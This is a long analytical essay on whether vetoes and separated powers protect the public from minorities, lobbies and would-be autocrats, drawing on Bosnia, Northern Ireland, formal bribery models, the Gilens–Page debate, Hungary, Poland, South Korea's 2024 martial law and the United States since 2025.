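One way to make vetoes harder to abuse is to list the subjects they cover, as Kosovo does with education, language, religious freedom and several others. But the list may omit a threat that its drafters did not foresee. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* considers requiring communities to justify each veto instead, and discusses what should count as a good justification. The article is political philosophy that draws on examples, and it does not test statistically which kinds of veto work best.

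The article bases its answer on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people should defend important laws with reasons that other citizens could accept as free and equal. To use a veto, a community would have to show both that the measure threatened one of its vital interests and that blocking it was fair to everyone else. The article suggests human rights law as a practical standard, and favours letting an equality or human rights commission apply it.

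The article's own example shows a weakness in this standard. Suppose a bill would let local councils allocate public housing, and a community tries to veto it because councils have discriminated against it in the past. Human rights law guarantees adequate housing but does not say which level of government should allocate it, so the veto would fail, even though the article accepts that the councils might then discriminate. In Northern Ireland, housing discrimination by councils was a major grievance of the Catholic minority in the 1960s, and part of the remedy was to take responsibility for housing away from the councils. A test that rejects this veto would let a vulnerable minority complain only after the harm was done.

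Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, propose a more detailed test. They would have an umpire ask four questions that many constitutional courts already use to judge whether a law is proportionate:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is it likely to achieve that aim?
3. Could a less restrictive measure achieve it equally well?
4. Do the benefits justify the burdens on others?

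Courts normally put these questions only to the government. Levy and O'Flynn would make both sides answer them, because either the bill or the veto may be unjust. A bill banning gay couples from marrying would fail the test, and so would a party's veto of a bill allowing them to marry.

A Canadian case shows how asking the third question can lead to a compromise. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Quebec had good reason to protect French and that requiring French-only shop signs served that aim. But the court struck the rule down for going further than necessary, and suggested that Quebec could instead require French to be the most prominent language on signs. An umpire could use the same reasoning to reject a ban on a language without letting the community that speaks it veto every language law.

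The fourth question leaves the umpire much more discretion. Levy and O'Flynn want the communities to explain how much each interest matters to them, but the umpire would still have to weigh those interests against each other. A community that distrusts the state may see little difference between losing to an umpire and losing to the majority.

Bosnia's constitution limits the Constitutional Court to checking whether delegates followed the procedure for a vital interest veto, but since 2004 the court has also judged whether a bill really harms a community's vital interests. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* suggests that delegates rarely use the veto because of this review. Herenda thinks the more likely reason is that politicians avoid proposing bills they expect others to veto, or stop such bills earlier.

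The court has two judges from each named group and three international judges, yet Serb parties have disputed its authority and obstructed appointments. Republika Srpska has also suspended its rulings. Levy and O'Flynn would prefer a commission or a panel of randomly chosen citizens, partly to keep courts out of such disputes. But a commission that can only give advice is easy to ignore, and one with binding powers could face the same hostility as the court.

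Northern Ireland's parties agreed on a milder reform in 2020. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties and a statement of its grounds, and the Assembly then has 14 days to consider it. Nobody can reject a petition for giving bad reasons. Members submitted none in the next two years, but the reform did not change a stronger veto. The largest unionist or nationalist party could still bring down the government by leaving it, without gathering signatures or giving reasons. The DUP did so in February 2022 over post-Brexit trade rules, and Northern Ireland had no functioning government for two years.

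## Do veto points help wealthy and organised minorities?

Unlike the named communities in Bosnia and Cyprus, landowners and hospital companies rarely have a veto of their own, so they have to win over someone who does. How well checks protect the public from such groups therefore depends on how many officials the groups must win over and how much it costs to win over each one.

### Buying a law and blocking one

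Suppose a legislature has one chamber of five members, and each member's vote is equally hard for a cartel to change, whether through a bribe, campaign money, a promised job or a persuasive report. The cartel must win over three members either to pass a law that all five oppose or to block a law that all five support.

With a second chamber of five members, the cartel needs six votes to pass its own law instead of three, because it must win a majority in each chamber. To block someone else's law, it still needs only three votes in either chamber. Other checks widen this gap between the support needed to pass a law and the support needed to block one.

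| Who must agree to a law | Votes to pass one that everybody opposes | Votes to block one that everybody supports |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five in one chamber | 3 | 3 |
| Three of five in each of two chambers | 6 | 3 |
| Four of five in each of two chambers | 8 | 2 |
| Three of five in each of two chambers, and a president whom they cannot override | 7 | 1 |

A second chamber can even make it cheaper for a lobby to block a law. Suppose each chamber has five members and decides by majority, and a vote costs 10 in the old chamber and 4 in the new one. Passing a law now takes three votes in both chambers, so the cost rises from 30 to 42. Blocking one takes three votes in either chamber, so the cost falls from 30 to 12. Some members also usually agree with the lobby already. If two of the five members in a chamber dislike a bill, the lobby needs to buy only one more vote to block it.

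A cartel that pays to block a bill may have to pay again next year, because the bill's supporters can bring it back. A law that the cartel has bought stays in force until somebody repeals it. The cartel might need six votes to get a subsidy, but only three to defeat each attempt to repeal it. Checks therefore protect the public fairly well from new favours but rather badly from existing ones.

### Setting politicians against each other

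Separated powers can also stop politicians from taking public money for themselves, a private gain that economists call a "rent". *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models how this works. Elections alone don't prevent rents, because a government that expects to lose office anyway has no reason to limit what it takes. Voters therefore have to tolerate some rents to give politicians a reason not to take more.

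In the model, checks help when two bodies have conflicting interests and must agree on policy. Suppose the president decides how much tax to raise, the legislature decides how to spend it, and public services cost 80. If the president raises 100, the legislators can keep the extra 20 for themselves. The president has a reason to raise only 80, because he would share the blame for high taxes but get none of the extra money. His self-interest therefore limits what the legislators can take, much as Madison hoped ambition would counteract ambition.

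Dividing power does not by itself protect voters. If the president and the legislature could each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, each would want to take the money first, and voters could be worse off than under a single ruler. *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a working paper by the same economists, calls this a "common pool" problem.

Even a well-designed separation of powers has drawbacks. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), by Persson and his colleagues, compares a model of a presidential system with a model of a parliamentary one. The parliamentary government wastes more money, but it comes closer to providing the public goods people need and redistributes income towards a majority.

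None of this work includes a rich minority that offers politicians money, and adding one can reverse the conclusion that voters should want checks.

### When checks make a president cheap to bribe

In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) imagine a country with a poor majority and a rich minority. Voters first decide in a referendum whether the constitution will include checks. They then elect a president and a legislator, and the poor choose both from their own ranks. Everyone learns only after the election whether the rich have managed to organise. If they have, they can offer a politician a bribe in return for a particular policy. Finally, the politicians set taxes, up to a maximum, and divide the revenue.

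A politician's utility is

V = αv(R + b) + (1 − α)U

where R is the politician's rents, b is any bribe, and U is the income of a typical member of the politician's own group. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the politician cares about private gain compared with the group. The function v rises with private gain, but more and more slowly, so the first thousand dollars matter much more than the hundredth thousand.

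An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the maximum tax raises 100, and the president wants to maximise 2√(20x) + T, where x is the president's private gain and T the money that goes to the poor. The president then prefers to keep each extra unit until x reaches 20, and to give any further units to the poor.

| | President's private gain | Money for the poor | President's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
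| No checks, no bribe | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| No checks, bribe of 60 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Checks, no bribe | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Checks, bribe of 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Without checks, the president keeps 20 and gives 80 to the poor. This is the president's favourite outcome, so the rich would have to offer a bribe of 60 to save 40 in payments to the poor.

With checks, the legislator can reassign any rents and would take them all, so the president leaves none and the poor get the full 100. But a president with no private gains puts a high value on the first money offered. A bribe of 20 from the rich is now enough to get the president to cut payments to the poor by 40, which leaves the rich 20 better off.

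The poor majority thus gets 80 without checks. With checks, it gets 100 if the rich don't bribe the president and 60 if they do, so it is better off without checks if it thinks bribery is more likely than not. When presidents care much more about money than about their own group, the rich can bribe them to stop all the payments. The poor should then reject checks if the probability that the rich will organise is greater than the share of revenue that an unchecked president would keep.

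In the model, the rich can lose by becoming better organised. Up to a point, better organisation lets them bribe politicians successfully more often, but beyond that point voters abolish the checks, leaving the rich with no one they can bribe cheaply. Abolition can also become more attractive to voters when the government can raise more revenue, for example from oil. In a version of the model with a different utility function, greater inequality has the same effect.

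Good courts make checks safer for the poor. If honest judges catch half of all bribes, the danger of bribery halves. Even corrupt judges can help, because the rich must then bribe both the president and the judge. In the example above, they would pay each of them 5 and save only 20. The poor would still get 80, as much as an unchecked president would give them, so they would have no reason to abolish the checks.

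The model shows how a check on politicians can weaken protection against the rich, but it makes strong assumptions about the unchecked president. Because it covers only one term, the president takes 20 and stops, and has no later election to cancel or opponents to jail. It also assumes that the poor can elect someone who cares about them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if presidents cared only about their own gains, the poor would never want to remove the checks.

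### Three referendums in Latin America

Acemoglu and his colleagues tried to explain why Latin American voters had repeatedly approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. In Venezuela, 72 percent of those voting in December 1999 approved a constitution that replaced two legislative chambers with one and gave President Hugo Chávez more power over the economy. In September 2008, 64 percent of Ecuadorian voters approved a constitution that let President Rafael Correa dissolve the legislature and run for another term. In January 2009, 61 percent of Bolivian voters approved a constitution that strengthened President Evo Morales and relaxed the limit on his terms.

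All three countries had recently elected presidents who promised change and then abandoned or failed to deliver it. Ecuadorians elected Abdalá Bucaram in 1996 after he promised to redistribute income, but he cut spending instead, and protests forced him out within a year. Lucio Gutiérrez later won there on a left-wing platform, dropped it, and fell to another uprising in 2005. In Venezuela, Carlos Andrés Pérez introduced free-market reforms after campaigning on a completely different programme. Voters who had seen this had some reason to think that the rich could win over whomever they elected.

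Correa encouraged this view. He told supporters, "We won the elections, but not power", and said the real power lay with banks, the old parties and media friendly to them. Chávez likewise blamed a democracy that served only "the oligarchical sectors". Many Bolivians seem to have welcomed the change, since the share satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009.

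These cases fit the model, but they don't show that voters reasoned as it assumes. Acemoglu and his colleagues acknowledge that none of the presidents argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. Other explanations for the votes include economic decline and high oil prices in Venezuela, and the rise of indigenous politics in Bolivia. Voters also had to accept or reject each constitution as a whole, so anyone who wanted the new social rights had to vote for a stronger president too.

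Bolivia kept more of its checks than the other two countries because Morales's party lacked the two-thirds majority in the constitutional assembly that it needed to get everything it wanted. The party had to give up its plans for a single legislative chamber and unlimited re-election. In Venezuela, the unchecked presidency later became a dictatorship, a danger that a one-term model leaves out.

### Whose wishes predict American policy?

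The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure who gets their way in the United States, where most influence takes legal forms such as lobbying and donations. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) uses 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also recorded which side major interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

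Gilens and Page found that the wishes of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they put all three groups in one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but for average citizens it fell from 0.64 to 0.03. They concluded that average citizens usually got what they wanted only when the affluent wanted it too. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

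Bashir (2015) re-examined their data, and the results do not seem to show domination by the affluent. On the 185 questions where the middle and the affluent were on opposite sides, the middle got its way 47 percent of the time. The affluent won 32 percent of the time when they faced both the middle and the interest groups, and the middle won 30 percent of the time when it faced both the affluent and the interest groups.

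The coefficients are hard to trust because the two income groups mostly agree, which makes it difficult to separate the influence of one from that of the other. Bashir showed this with artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 percent of trials, the original method still produced an estimate of practically no influence for average citizens. The original model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in the proposals' outcomes.

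Bashir also found that when people in the middle and the affluent disagreed, the middle was more likely to prefer the status quo, so a bias towards the status quo would have helped the middle. The affluent often failed to get changes too. When at least 80 percent of them wanted a change, it happened 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent when at least 80 percent of the middle wanted one. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups because there were more of them, but individual groups of the two kinds had about equal influence.

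Agreement between the classes can be interpreted in two ways. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that policy usually matches what middle-income citizens want, which would explain why they don't revolt. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected that citizens who get a policy only because richer people happen to want it have no protection when those richer people change their minds.

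A newer criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals that one income group liked more than another. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole set of data disappears or reverses within parts of it. In an illustration from a reader of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, officials give equal weight to rich and poor. Proposals backed by 20 percent of both groups have a 20 percent chance of passing, and those backed by 80 percent of both have an 80 percent chance. Two other proposals, one backed by 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich and the other by the reverse, each have a 50 percent chance.

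A researcher who looks only at those last two will see support among the poor rise from 30 to 70 percent while the chance of passing stays at 50 percent, and may conclude that officials ignore the poor. The same method would lead to the same conclusion about the rich.

Enns finds that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other people do. In an exchange on his blog (2026), Gelman said this sounded close to what most people had taken from the earlier research. Enns replied that this was hard to call an advantage, since the pattern also appears for proposals that most affluent people oppose. That is a fair point, and nobody has yet explained the pattern. There is no longer good support for the claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence, but the claim that richer people have more has survived.

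We can also learn little about the very rich from this debate. Someone at the 90th percentile of income may be a well-paid dentist, and the surveys include too few billionaires to analyse. The surveys also usually leave out ideas that never became serious proposals. If twenty landowners can keep land reform off the agenda, there will be no survey question about it and no recorded defeat for the majority.

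### Inequality in countries with fewer vetoes

If veto points were the main source of rich people's influence, countries with few veto points should treat rich and poor much more equally. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that German policy also followed the better-off when social classes disagreed, even though private money matters much less in German campaigns. Researchers have found a similar tilt in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which has had a single-chamber parliament since 1971. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared a larger set of countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) and found only a small advantage for the rich. Some of this work follows Gilens's methods, so Enns's criticism may apply to it too.

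Differences between countries in actual incomes are larger. In *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, Stepan and Linz (2011) counted the "electorally generated" veto players, which exclude courts, in 23 long-standing, wealthy democracies. Henry Farrell reports in The American Prospect that 12.5 countries had one such player and 7.5 had two, with one country split between the categories. Switzerland and Australia had three. Only the United States had four: the House, the Senate, the president and the states, whose consent is needed to amend the constitution.

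Stepan and Linz found that countries with more veto players tended to have more inequality, and they think the vetoes are a cause. This is plausible because markets and new technology can make incomes less equal without any new law, while reducing inequality usually requires a new law, which any veto player can block. They also point out that the US Senate is both the least proportional and the most powerful of the upper chambers they compared.

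But the correlation depends heavily on a few countries. Only three of the 23 have more than two veto players, and the United States differs from the rest in many other ways, including its weak unions and its history of slavery and segregation. The US count also includes the states, although ordinary tax and welfare laws don't need their consent. Farrell notes that in Switzerland and Australia, the obstacle to reform was often a referendum. A referendum lets a majority of voters block reform, which is very different from a veto that a rich minority can use. Ganghof (2003) raises the more general problem that researchers in such studies have to work out what the veto players want, since Tsebelis's theory implies that four players who agree are no obstacle.

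Vetoes cannot by themselves explain the rise in American income inequality since 1968, because the House, the Senate and the president had the same vetoes in 1968 and 2013. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. The American index fell to 0.388 in 1968, its lowest on record, according to a passage from Stepan and Linz quoted in The American Prospect. By 2013 it was 0.476, according to Jill Lepore's *Richer and Poorer*. The vetoes may still have made the rise harder to reverse.

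### Miller, Huq and American health insurance

In Boston Review, Miller argues that American checks have blocked many popular reforms, including a higher minimum wage and paid family leave. Miller's most detailed example is universal health insurance, which other rich countries adopted despite their own medical lobbies.

For much of the twentieth century, medical groups didn't have to build a blocking coalition from scratch. White Southern Democrats often chaired the two most important committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, and they wanted to stop reform because they feared that federal money would bring federal scrutiny of segregated hospitals. In the 1970s a bipartisan plan got through Ways and Means, but the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, would not bring it to the floor because he expected it to lose. Without a vote, the public couldn't tell which members to blame.

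The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed only after large concessions. In December 2009, Senate Democrats needed all 60 members of their caucus to end debate. Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, a state with several large insurance companies, refused to support a bill that included a public insurer, so the Democrats dropped it. The act also relied on the states to extend Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not force them to, and many at first refused.

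Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected in a response in Boston Review that Congress already had two chambers and powerful committees, and courts could already review its laws, during the New Deal of the 1930s and the Great Society of the 1960s. Congress still created Social Security, a national minimum wage and Medicare, which insures older people. Something else must therefore have changed, and Huq suggests shifts in party coalitions, polarisation and business strategy. Huq also thinks Miller pays too little attention to what checks do against a lawless president, a different danger from capture.

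Miller replied, also in Boston Review, that reformers in those two periods had extraordinary majorities. Franklin Roosevelt won his four elections by an average of 14.9 percentage points, and Lyndon Johnson won in 1964 by 22.6. When Congress passed the main New Deal and Great Society laws, Democrats held at least 57 percent of the seats in each chamber. In Miller's view, these majorities let the American government work for a while like a parliamentary one.

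Medicare supports the reply. Mills had blocked it for years, but he helped write the bill after the 1964 landslide. The late 1970s are harder for Miller to explain. Democrats held the presidency, about two thirds of the House and 61 Senate seats, yet no national health insurance plan passed. President Jimmy Carter had won by only two points, and he and Senator Edward Kennedy disagreed about what to propose. A majority has to agree on a bill as well as hold the seats, and its disagreements help opponents more when there are more veto points.

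Huq's objection therefore shows that vetoes do not always defeat reform, but they could still make it less likely. A rule that stops reforms with 55 percent support and allows those with 65 percent would produce the history that Huq describes. It would also serve the medical lobby well, since majorities of 65 percent are rare.

Once the Affordable Care Act was law, the same vetoes helped protect it. In 2017 the House voted to repeal much of it, which by official estimates would have left over 20 million more people without insurance. The Senate then rejected its own, narrower repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. But the vetoes did not prevent deep cuts to Medicaid in 2025, which Congress made through a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority.

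## Do separated powers stop a leader or small group from taking over the state?

Madison worried more about officials who take power for themselves than about lobbies that capture a government and work through its existing officials. To stop such officials, he relied on each branch to defend its own powers against the others.

### Do politicians defend their branch or their party?

The trouble with this theory is that most politicians have more to gain from their party than from the branch they serve in. A senator from the president's party usually wants the president to succeed, because that helps the senator win re-election and get laws passed. Defending the Senate against the president helps with neither, and may lead to a challenge in the next primary.

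According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that it was a fantasy to expect Congress's pride in its own powers to restrain a president of the same party. One party has controlled both Congress and the presidency more often than not since 1832.

Levinson and Pildes did not expect courts to check a president when Congress fails to. Judges usually uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or not objected, so a loyal Congress also makes the president more likely to win in court. They concluded that strongly independent judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary".

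The Senate's vote after the attack on the Capitol fits their account. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the building to stop Congress from certifying his defeat. The House impeached him, and all the Democrats and seven Republicans in the Senate voted to convict. That made 57 votes, ten short of the required two thirds. The other 43 Republicans voted to acquit. Many of them said the Senate could not try a president who had already left office, but party still predicts the votes far better than loyalty to the Senate does.

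An essay on the legal blog Take Care (2018) offers more reason for hope, because a president also faces rivals outside Congress and the courts, such as states, civil servants, military officers and the press. These rivals answer to different people, so a president would go unchecked only if nearly all of them gave way at once. Suppose there are five rivals and each has an even chance of giving way. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give way is 1 in 32. If their decisions all depend on the president's popularity, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2.

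Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, argue that American institutions are less independent of one another than they look. Small states have extra weight in the Senate and therefore in the electoral college, which chooses the president. The president and the Senate choose the judges. As rural voters moved towards the Republicans, the party's advantage in one institution spread to the others. The Democrats can still overcome this advantage, since they have just won 56 Senate seats.

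### How elected leaders take over gradually

Aziz Huq, one of Miller's critics, and his colleague Tom Ginsburg distinguish a sudden collapse of democracy from a slow decline in elections, free speech and the rule of law. They call this slow decline "constitutional retrogression", which is much the same as democratic erosion. Huq and Ginsburg (2019) cite a study of 52 cases between 1974 and 2008 in which a country stopped being fully democratic. In 48 of them, the change was gradual and incomplete.

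Leaders who erode a democracy typically combine several methods. They amend the constitution, often to stay in office longer, and weaken the courts and legislature that could stop them. They replace independent officials with loyal ones, who can then investigate opponents but not allies. They pressure journalists and civic groups, and change the election rules so that the opposition can compete but will probably lose.

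Most of these steps can be legal. Leaders trying to get around a term limit used a constitutional amendment in 36 percent of attempts before 1990 and in about three quarters since. Gradual change also provokes less resistance. A coup happens on a particular day, so opponents know when to act and can expect others to act too. A single law about judicial appointments is a less clear signal, and by the time the pattern is obvious, the court that might have helped them may have new judges.

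It is hard to say how common erosion is. Using Polity, a database that rates countries from −10 to 10, Huq and Ginsburg found 37 declines in 25 countries that did not end in outright autocracy. They estimate that about one country in eight will go through such a decline. But 17 of the 37 declines were only one point, including one in the Czech Republic in 2006, and the list omits Hungary, which they treat as a leading example.

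### Hungary after 2010

Hungary's parliament has one chamber, which chooses the prime minister and could change the constitution with the votes of two thirds of its members. In April 2010, after a deep recession had discredited the Socialist government, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats.

The Constitutional Court was the main remaining check. Fidesz changed how parliament nominated the court's judges so that nominations no longer needed the opposition's agreement, took away much of the court's power over taxes and budgets, and raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. An older clause required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could repeal that clause. Fidesz did so and passed its own constitution in 2011.

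Parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in late 2012, but by then replacements held many of the posts. A new electoral system favored the largest party even more than the old one had. In 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the vote.

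Fidesz used supermajority rules, which normally protect the opposition, to protect itself. The constitution it passed required a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the laws on many subjects, and it gave its appointees to several important offices terms of nine or twelve years. A later government with 51 percent of the seats could have governed but not undone much of this.

A second chamber might not have helped, because Fidesz would probably have controlled both chambers if voters had elected them on the same day. A smaller parliamentary majority might have made more difference, as it did in Poland, where the Law and Justice party won the presidency and a majority in parliament in 2015 but not enough seats to amend the constitution.

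So Law and Justice attacked Poland's constitutional court with ordinary laws. One required 13 of the court's 15 judges to take part in each decision, when fewer than 13 had undisputed appointments. If the court had obeyed, it could not have ruled on that law or any other. It struck the law down anyway in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the ruling. Law and Justice lost its parliamentary majority in 2023, but its ally President Andrzej Duda could still veto the new government's bills and blocked attempts to repair the courts. His veto protected a status quo that Law and Justice had created by dismantling other checks.

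Hungary's opposition avoided this problem by winning a two-thirds majority. In April 2026, Tisza, a new party led by former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, received about 53 percent of the vote. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reported that this gave it 138 of the 199 seats with nearly all votes counted. Late ballots added several more, and the final count confirmed the two-thirds majority, as CGTN (2026) reported. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza would have reached two thirds even without the rule that awards extra seats to winners.

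Orbán conceded the same night (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic 2026, *Hungary election*). Hungary's checks had failed to stop him for 16 years, but he had kept elections that he could lose. Magyar now has the same power Orbán had to rewrite the constitution, and must decide whether to restore limits on that power.

### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried to take over the state in one night with soldiers, whereas Orbán took years and mostly used laws. At about 10:30 pm on December 3, 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of working against the state. The military then announced a ban on political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and took control of the media.

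About nine in ten constitutions have rules for emergencies, and Huq and Ginsburg report that four fifths of those require at least two institutions to take part. In South Korea, the president can declare martial law alone but must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. President Yoon's opponents held 192 of the 300 seats, so they could force him to lift it if enough of them could reach the chamber.

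Police blocked the gates, and some members climbed the fence. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while parliamentary staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. At about 1 am, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 am.

The constitution gave the Assembly the right to vote, but soldiers could still have prevented the vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, but Kwak did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, said Yoon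 had told him to help round up politicians, but he did not do so either. Yoon disputed their accounts.

South Korea's Constitutional Court later found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers and police may not have needed to refuse outright, because a soldier who walks slowly or asks for an order to be repeated can give the members inside a few more minutes.

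Soldiers in this position have to guess what everyone else will do, because they may face prison for obeying if the president fails or for refusing if he succeeds. The vote made failure look much more likely, because every officer could now see that the order was illegal and that even some of the president's own party opposed it. Huq and Ginsburg's point about coups applies here, since nobody could mistake what was happening. Yoon's need for so many people was also a protection, which would weaken if AI could replace soldiers and officials.

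Refusal to cooperate can also protect a president. The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7 because most of his party walked out and only 195 members voted, short of the 200 votes needed. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 to 85, with at least 12 votes from his party. When investigators came to arrest him on January 3, his bodyguards blocked them for hours. The investigators returned on January 15 with many more police, most of the guards stood aside, and Yoon surrendered.

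Removing Yoon from office required the votes of six Constitutional Court judges. Three of the nine seats were vacant when the Assembly impeached him, so at first a single judge could have kept him in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies. The Assembly then impeached Han, and his replacement appointed two judges. On April 4, 2025, all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

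### How often do elected strongmen succeed?

Hungary and South Korea are poor guides to how often checks work because they are famous cases. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy* (2020), the political scientist Kurt Weyland criticized books on democratic breakdown for mostly studying countries where democracy died. He set out to also include leaders who failed to destroy democracy.

Weyland looked at populist presidents and prime ministers in Europe and Latin America. By "populist" he meant leaders who rely on a direct, personal bond with a mass of unorganised followers instead of on a party or other institution. He found 30 besides Trump, and judged that six of them had ended democracy: Orbán, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador. In *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, Weyland (2024) counted seven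 cases in which democracy ended, out of 40 populist governments between 1985 and 2020. The seventh was under Nayib Bukele in El Salvador.

That is a share of 20 percent in the first study and 17.5 percent in the second. Weyland reports in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* that other researchers put the share at about a quarter and found substantial damage in about a third of cases.

In Weyland's account, a leader can take over the state only when institutions are weak and a rare opportunity lets the leader become hugely popular. The weaker the institutions, the smaller that opportunity needs to be. The table sorts the first 30 leaders by these two conditions.

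| Setting | Leaders | Opportunity needed | Had it | Ended democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unstable Latin American countries | 7 | Oil or gas windfall | 3 | 3 |
| Other Latin American countries | 12 | Economic and security crises together | 1 | 1 |
| Europe, including Turkey | 11 | Economic crisis | 2 | 2 |

In Weyland's cases, every leader who had the necessary opportunity ended democracy, and no other leader did. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Weyland worked out the conditions from the same cases. The double crisis appears only once, in Peru, where Fujimori faced hyperinflation and a guerrilla war, though Weyland later added Bukele to this group. Some of the classifications are also odd. Weyland classifies Greece as having no economic crisis when Alexis Tsipras took office in 2015, perhaps because the worst years were over, although its economy had shrunk by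 about a quarter since 2008.

The cases still show what got in leaders' way. In Europe it was often coalition partners. Proportional elections rarely give one party a majority, and Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia both depended on allies who wouldn't give them everything they wanted and who were therefore, in effect, veto players.

Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and he accepted the ruling. Carlos Menem of Argentina gave up a similar plan because of opposition within his own party. In Honduras, soldiers removed Manuel Zelaya in 2009 on the Supreme Court's orders. Weyland counts this as democracy surviving, but many governments called it a coup. Relying on the military to defend a constitution is risky because it can also overthrow elected presidents.

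Checks worked least well against leaders with enormous support. More than 80 percent of Peruvians approved when Fujimori closed Congress and the courts in 1992. Voters may also want checks removed because, for example, they believe the rich control the politicians who use them. In such cases the majority helps the leader usurp power, so Madison's two dangers occur together.

Weyland's counts are good evidence that most elected strongmen fail to end democracy. In *Populism and Democracy*, a review of the later book, Julio Carrión thinks the counts should settle that question. But the counts show only whether democracy ended. Weyland classifies Poland under Law and Justice as a democracy that survived, despite what happened to its constitutional court, and Hungary as one that ended, although its voters threw Orbán out in 2026.

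### The United States since 2025

Weyland scored the United States as having none of his risk factors and thought its democracy safe. Huq and Ginsburg were more worried. In Just Security's *The U.S. Constitution and the Risk of Democratic Backsliding*, they accepted that the Constitution is very hard to amend but thought it offered little protection against the other methods of eroding democracy if Congress went along with the president.

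From January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. Congress mostly went along with the president. A law on national emergencies allows members to force a vote on ending one. In March 2025 the House majority gave up this power over the emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, in order to help a president of its own party. It passed a rule under which the remaining days of the session did not count as days for the purpose of forcing such a vote.

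Lower courts resisted much more. In Boston Review, Huq credits judges with slowing the unlawful seizure of immigrants and the withholding of federal money in the first hundred days of Trump's second term. But the government did not always obey. In March 2025 a judge ordered it to turn around planes carrying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes continued there.

The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration by mid-July 2025. In 57 of them, judges or plaintiffs accused it of defying or evading the courts. About two thirds of the lawsuits involved no such accusation, so officials usually seem to have complied, though far less reliably than judicial checks require. In January 2026 the chief federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that the immigration service had violated in 74 cases there, nearly all that month.

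The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against the president on important questions of power.

| Case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| *Trump v. United States* (July 2024) | Former presidents have full immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts |
| *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025) | Trump could dismiss members of two labour boards while they sued, although Congress had protected them from dismissal without cause |
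| *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) | Judges generally cannot block a policy for people who are not part of a lawsuit |
| *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025) | Trump could not deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while the case continued |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) | The emergency powers law that Trump had used for tariffs does not authorise them |

Levinson and Pildes's theory does not explain the last two decisions very well, since one party still controlled Congress and the presidency. Two justices Trump had appointed joined the majority against his tariffs. Trump announced new tariffs under a different law the same day, so the ruling changed his legal method more than his policy.

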